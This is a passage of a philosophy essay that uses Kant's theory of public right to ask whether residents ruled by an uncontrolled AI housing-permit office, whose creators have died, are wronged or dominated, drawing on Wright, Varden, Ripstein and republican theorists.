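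A choice can have lasting effects on people without making them subject to the person who made it. So the continuing effects of releasing an AI are not enough to make the people it rules subject to those who released it. Suppose a soldier buries a mine in a field, and forty years later it kills a farmer. If burying it was wrong, the soldier is answerable for the farmer's death, but he was never the farmer's master, since he could not spare or threaten the farmer and had probably never heard of him.

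Responsibility and rule are completely separate in the case of the orphaned office, because the officials who released it are dead. If they had no right to release it, their deaths don't change that, and the residents can still blame them for the cruelty of its housing policy. But the residents are not subject to the officials' choice. The officials can't revise the criteria or decide whether to grant the nurse an exception, and she has no reason to fear or flatter them. Kolodny's point that the dead cannot be our superiors applies to them even if they wrote every line of the original criteria.

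The dead officials can be answerable for the release even though they can no longer respond. Kant distinguishes two kinds of imputation (6:227). Anyone can judge that a person was the author of a deed, but only a judge or a court can impute it to him with legal effect. The residents can still judge that the officials were responsible for the release, though no court can now punish them.

The town might still owe the nurse something. A town still owes its debts after the councillors who incurred them have died, so if the officials released the office in the town's name, the present council may have to compensate the people the release has harmed. The nurse could then sue the council, perhaps successfully. But winning would not make the council her ruler, because it can't steer the office any more than the dead officials can. Even if the council apologised and paid for her taxis to work, the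 office would still decide who lived near the hospital.

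## Whether people can be wronged when no person rules them

If the orphaned office fails all three standards for having choice in Kant's sense, the nurse is subject neither to the system nor to the dead officials who released it. Losing the flat near the hospital then looks like mere bad luck.

Kant says more than this in the second half of the Doctrine of Right, on public right. The first half, on private right, deals with what one person may do to another. Public right deals with the condition in which people live together, and Kant thinks this condition can be defective even if nobody in it has mistreated anyone.

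### Permits that are not law

Suppose the nurse's aunt lived in the flat near the hospital for forty years and left it to her in a will. The office has issued a permit for the same flat to a bus driver, who has moved in with his children. Both are honest, but she believes a will settles whose home it is, and he believes a permit does. Kant says that without a public authority, each person may do what seems right to her without depending on anyone else's opinion (6:312). Even well-meaning people will therefore disagree about their rights, and no judge will be competent to decide between them. He calls this condition "devoid of justice" and distinguishes it from a condition of injustice.

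The lock opens for the driver, but unless his permit is law or applies law, it gives him no right that the nurse must respect. Kant holds that only the united will of the people can make law, and *Rightful Machines* (Wright 2022) quotes his argument (6:313–314). Kant argues that someone who decides for another person can always wrong that person, but nobody can wrong himself by what he decides for himself. Laws therefore have to come from a will in which all decide the same thing for all.

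If an AI without choice passes this test, it does so for the same reason the weather would, which is that it cannot wrong anyone. Yet the weather does not make laws. The nurse is an author of the people's laws, so they do not wrong her. The office's permits have no author, so they cannot wrong her, but they cannot put her under an obligation either.

Elijah (2025), in *Kantian-Republicanism*, explains how a state can oblige people when a stranger can't. On his reading of Kant, the state acts as the people's agent, so what it says counts as what they say. Kant bases this on what Elijah calls noumenal authorisation, a consent people give other than by ordinary agreement. Elijah rejects this and proposes popular control instead. The orphaned office plainly fails his test. It also fails Kant's version, even though a consent that nobody can observe could be stretched to cover almost anything,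 because an agent has to act in someone's name and, on Kant's definitions, a thing doesn't act at all.

A refusal under law is also a different kind of bad luck from being kept out by a machine that nobody authorised. In *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham report Pettit's test, under which authority is legitimate if people can regard a decision that frustrates them as "just tough luck". They can do so only if they share equally in influence over the government and it takes a direction they all welcome. If the nurse loses the flat under a housing statute of that kind, she has reason to accept the result and leave the driver in peace. She can also call it bad luck if the machine keeps her out, but she has no reason to accept that this settles anything.

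### A quiet town without justice

The residents' town can be in a state of nature even though nobody has stolen a home there in decades, the doors lock, and everyone knows where everyone else lives. Kant contrasts the state of nature with a civil condition, not with society (6:242). People in a state of nature can have families and clubs and get on well, but they lack public laws that secure what belongs to each of them. On Ripstein's reading, they need someone entitled to make laws, someone entitled to enforce them and someone entitled to judge disputes. The office does something close to all three jobs, but nobody has given it the right to do any of them.

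Kant holds that people who want to stay in a condition where nobody's rights are secure against violence do one another no wrong when they fight, since each accepts for himself what he does to the rest. But they do "wrong in the highest degree" by choosing to remain in that condition (6:307–308). In a note, he gives the example of an army that promises a besieged garrison safe passage and then mistreats the soldiers as they march out. That army cannot complain if its enemy later does the same. Both sides still do wrong, because their conduct leaves the idea of right with no force between them. Kant calls such conduct formally rather than materially wrong.

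Suppose every resident, the nurse included, prefers the office to the bother of politics. They hold no elections and cheat on their applications whenever they can. None of them can complain about the others' cheating, but on Kant's view they are all doing wrong. A wrong without a victim is an odd idea, but it is less odd once children are born in the town, because they have never accepted its condition and the adults are bringing them up in a place where nobody has to recognise any claim they make to a home.

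Kant's accusation applies only to people who choose to remain in a condition without justice. If the office sealed every building in which the residents tried to hold a meeting or a trial, they would be in that condition through no fault of their own. Kant could then say that their condition was defective and that they must leave it when they can, but not that anyone had done wrong.

### Force, law and freedom

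In his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (7:330–331), Kant classifies political conditions by whether they contain freedom, law and force.

| Condition | Freedom | Law | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Despotism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Barbarism | No | No | Yes |
| Republic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kant thought that only a republic deserves to be called a true civil constitution. The Kant Lexicon, which also draws on his lectures and notes, lists a further condition, savagery, in which there is freedom but neither law nor force.

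The controlled permit office could be part of a republic. Its locks supply force, and if an assembly representing the residents makes the housing law, the officials only have to apply it. But the officials in the example set the criteria and can also overturn any refusal. Kant elsewhere defines despotism as a condition in which the same person makes the laws and carries them out. Unless an assembly has authority over these officials, they are despots in this sense, even if they are modest and have no wish to tell anyone how to be happy. According to the Kant Lexicon, laws in such a state express the will of those in power and not the will of everyone.

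The released office starts with the housing statute the town had on the day of the release. There is law and force, but the residents can no longer make the office follow a new law. As the office revises its methods, its decisions drift from the statute, until the locks no longer enforce anything that anyone enacted. Housing has then passed from despotism to something like barbarism, though the town's schools and courts may still be republican. Varden, in *Kant's Four Political Conditions*, says that actual states generally contain such mixtures.

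Barbarism seems to describe the orphaned office even better, but that depends on how one translates *Gewalt*, the German word for the third element. Mary Gregor translated it as "force". Varden prefers "violence", partly because Kant himself glosses the word with the Latin *violentia* (6:307). On her reading, he means a destructive power that human beings cause and direct at other human beings, rather than physical power in general. If she is right, an office with no living person behind it contains no *Gewalt*, just as a landslide contains none. The residents would then be living in anarchy if they respected one another's homes under rules they all accepted, and in savagery if they did not.

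One could object that the dead officials fitted the locks to keep people out, so their violence continues, like that of the soldier who buried a mine. But Kant is classifying the ways people live together, and the dead no longer live with anyone. Living people can still use force, though. When the driver shuts the door that the office has opened for him and holds it against the nurse, he is using force against her with no law to support him.

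### What the residents owe one another

The residents owe the office nothing, but they have a duty to each other. Kant's postulate of public right (6:307) requires people who cannot avoid living side by side to leave the state of nature and enter a rightful condition together. This duty depends on having neighbours. If everyone else moved away and the office still refused the nurse the flat, she would not need a court and would have no one to set one up with.

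The residents cannot control the office, but they may not need to in order to have justice. They could elect an assembly, pass a housing law and appoint judges. If a judge found in favour of the nurse, bailiffs could make the driver hand over the flat. The office would go on issuing permits, and the town would deal with it as a riverside town deals with floods. The residents therefore lack justice because they have no authority of their own over housing, not simply because they can't control the office.

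Kant allows people to use force to bring one another into a rightful condition (6:312). The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Enlightenment* (2023) illustrates the idea with a quarrel over apples. One party draws a gun, but only to make the other appear before an arbiter widely recognised as fair. The book regards this force as justified because it respects both parties' rights. Similarly, the nurse may compel the driver to come before a judge, but being sure that she has understood her aunt's will correctly does not entitle her to throw his family out.

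Suppose a man with a fine seafront flat expects to lose it under any law the residents would pass, so he nails up the hall where they are about to elect an assembly. He wrongs the nurse and everyone else who came to vote, because they were doing what right requires of them and he hindered them by his own choice. He can't answer that people in a lawless condition do each other no wrong. Kant says this only of people who intend to stay in that condition, and the nurse showed that she doesn't by coming to vote.

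A neighbour who stays at home and ignores the new court is a harder case, because he hasn't stopped anyone from doing anything. But as long as he lives beside the nurse and accepts no judge except himself, whatever she has is insecure, because he may decide it isn't hers. Kant's permission to use force covers him as well, so he must have a duty to join. Varden adds that a new republic may forcibly exclude people who refuse to interact rightfully but still try to interact. He may leave or live under the court, but he can't insist on staying as his own judge.

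The nurse can therefore be wronged in the orphaned town, though only by the people in it. Her position also differs from someone who has merely had bad luck. When a landslide blocks a road, the neighbours have a good reason to dig together, but a driver who needs the road isn't entitled to force them to help. The nurse is entitled to force her neighbours to accept a common judge, even before any of them has harmed her. She would have this claim even if the office had given her the flat.

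### A machine that applies the people's law

None of this rules out a machine that applies law the people have made. Wright's *Rightful Machines* describes what such a machine would have to do. Wright argues that engineers should make machines conform to duties of right before trying to make them ethical. A machine can conform to duties of right without good motives or free will. The law also specifies these duties more precisely than other duties. A statute that tells drivers what to do at the scene of an accident is much easier to program than a general duty to help others.

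Wright's main example is the trolley problem, a set of puzzles about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, a bystander could stop it by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Public law has already settled that the man has a right not to die in order to help others. Wright says this right takes priority over anyone's private ethical opinion, including some people's view that pushing him would be right because it saves four lives on balance. In another version, the trolley's driver must either stay on course and kill five people or turn and kill one. Here legal duties conflict, and Wright says a public authority must decide which gives way. Authorities in different places may reasonably decide differently.

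If the statute gave the nurse the flat near the hospital, a rightful permit office would therefore ignore its own prediction that she would sleep better across town. Nor would it adopt a rule merely because a poll showed that most residents liked it. Wright warns that machines built on popular ethical preferences could end up managing people's lives for them.

But statutes sometimes contradict themselves. Suppose one clause gives hospital staff priority for ground-floor flats near the hospital, another gives priority to families with a disabled child, and only one such flat is vacant. Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, proposes software that would work out each consistent way of resolving such a conflict and then require that exactly one be selected. The selected answer would guide later cases. Wright says Kantian justice requires an authoritative ruling here,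 because any enforcement without one would be wrongful coercion. The controlled office can refer the matter to a court or an assembly. The orphaned office has nobody to refer it to, and if it selects an answer itself, it adds a rule to the town's law that no lawmaker chose. It could be a rightful machine only as long as the statute answered every question that came up.

The residents could repair this without regaining control of the machine. Suppose their new assembly passes a law that makes the office's permits count as titles to homes until the assembly decides otherwise, and a court hears any dispute about them. The driver's permit now gives him a right to the flat, as a winning lottery ticket would if the law said so. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions have paid far more attention to fairness than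 to why the people in control are entitled to decide. In this town, the assembly is entitled to decide what legally follows from the machine's output, even though nobody controls the machine.

### Reasons that nobody can give

Democratic theorists raise a further objection that applies even to a machine the people have lawfully adopted. An official who decides a case owes the person affected a reason that connects the law with the facts of her case, and she and others must be able to find out what that reason is. Systems that learn from data often meet neither requirement. Suppose the office refuses the nurse because her application resembles those of earlier tenants who moved out within a year. That is a fact about other people, and the statute may not mention it. It may also be impossible for anyone to find out that this was why the office refused her.

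Lazar makes a similar demand of governing power in general. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, he argues that the public must be able to know about such power and challenge it if necessary, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

Kant's own publicity test (8:381) doesn't support the objection very well. Kant holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim could succeed only in secret. The assembly could announce that an opaque machine would allot the flats, and the plan would work just as well. His comparison of the state's three powers to the steps of a syllogism (6:313) supports the objection better. The law is the major premise, and the verdict in a particular case is the conclusion, which has to follow from the premises. If nobody can show how the decision to refuse the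 nurse a flat follows from the housing statute, nobody can tell whether the office applied the statute or the refusal merely happened.

An opaque machine is much less objectionable if it only reads housing applications than if it decides who gets a home. Its defenders can point out that people are opaque too. A clerk can't explain how he recognises a face or reads bad handwriting, and nobody asks him to, so it would be unreasonable to demand more of a machine that did the same job. But once the clerk has read the nurse's application, his superiors do have to explain why the law denies her a flat.

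Some who press the objection would allow opaque machines into public administration as long as the public institutions around them still give reasons. The decision to use the machine must be made openly and with reasons, and people must hear the appeals. A Kantian has a further reason to require that people hear appeals. Kant, who has juries in mind, says that a people judges itself through fellow citizens whom it appoints for the purpose (6:317), and a machine is not a fellow citizen. It could sort ten thousand applications, and most residents might never question the result, but once the nurse contests her refusal, the verdict has to come from people who can say how the law applies to her.

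### Structures without a master

Even if the residents set up a court, they might go on treating one another according to their permits. Suppose shopkeepers give credit only to people with permits for the old town, and employers prefer them too. A woman without any permit finds that nobody will hire her. No one planned this, and no single shopkeeper could end it. Some theorists would say she is dominated even though she has no master.

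According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hasan and the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke tie domination to unequal standing before laws, norms and customs. Gädeke asks whether a mugger dominates his victim. If a man who has escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slaveholder, the robber can do as he likes with the slaveholder for a few minutes. But law and custom treat the robber as property, so he is still the one whom others dominate. Hasan goes further and holds that individuals as such never dominate anyone. The entry also describes how white Southerners kept racial segregation going without any great plan, by going about their lives as parents, teachers and salesmen. *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (Jørgensen 2023) likewise argues that people can be governed when no specific agent holds the power, and that this can be a problem of justice.

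Republicans answer with the facilitation view, which holds that people dominate one another through structures. This view fits the warehouse and the neighbours who are ready to evict the woman together, but it is less convincing for shopkeepers who have never discussed her and do not think they have any power over her. Hasan also objects that the view leaves no essential difference between a slaveholder and a bandit, since each has someone at his mercy.

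A Kantian has to agree with the republicans that only agents can constrain a person. A structure can't make choices, and if it could violate the innate right to freedom, it would be hard to explain why a volcano could not. But a Kantian doesn't have to agree that every complaint about freedom is about what one agent can do to another. Public right judges the condition that people share, and Kant thinks that condition can be wrong even when they don't wrong each other. A Kantian can also explain how a slaveholder differs from a bandit. The bandit breaks the law, but the law supports the slaveholder, so the slave has no court to turn to.

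A Kantian can therefore accept much of what Gädeke and Hasan say about unequal standing, provided that it describes a defect in people's shared condition rather than a master without a will. The orphaned office fits their account badly, because the structures they describe consist of what people believe and do, and the locks would keep working even if every resident stopped believing in them. The custom of ranking people by their permits fits better, since it would end if the residents gave it up. Each shopkeeper may be within his rights when he refuses the woman credit, and a kind one who gave it to her would hardly change her position. She needs a rule that binds all the shopkeepers, and only a public authority can make one.
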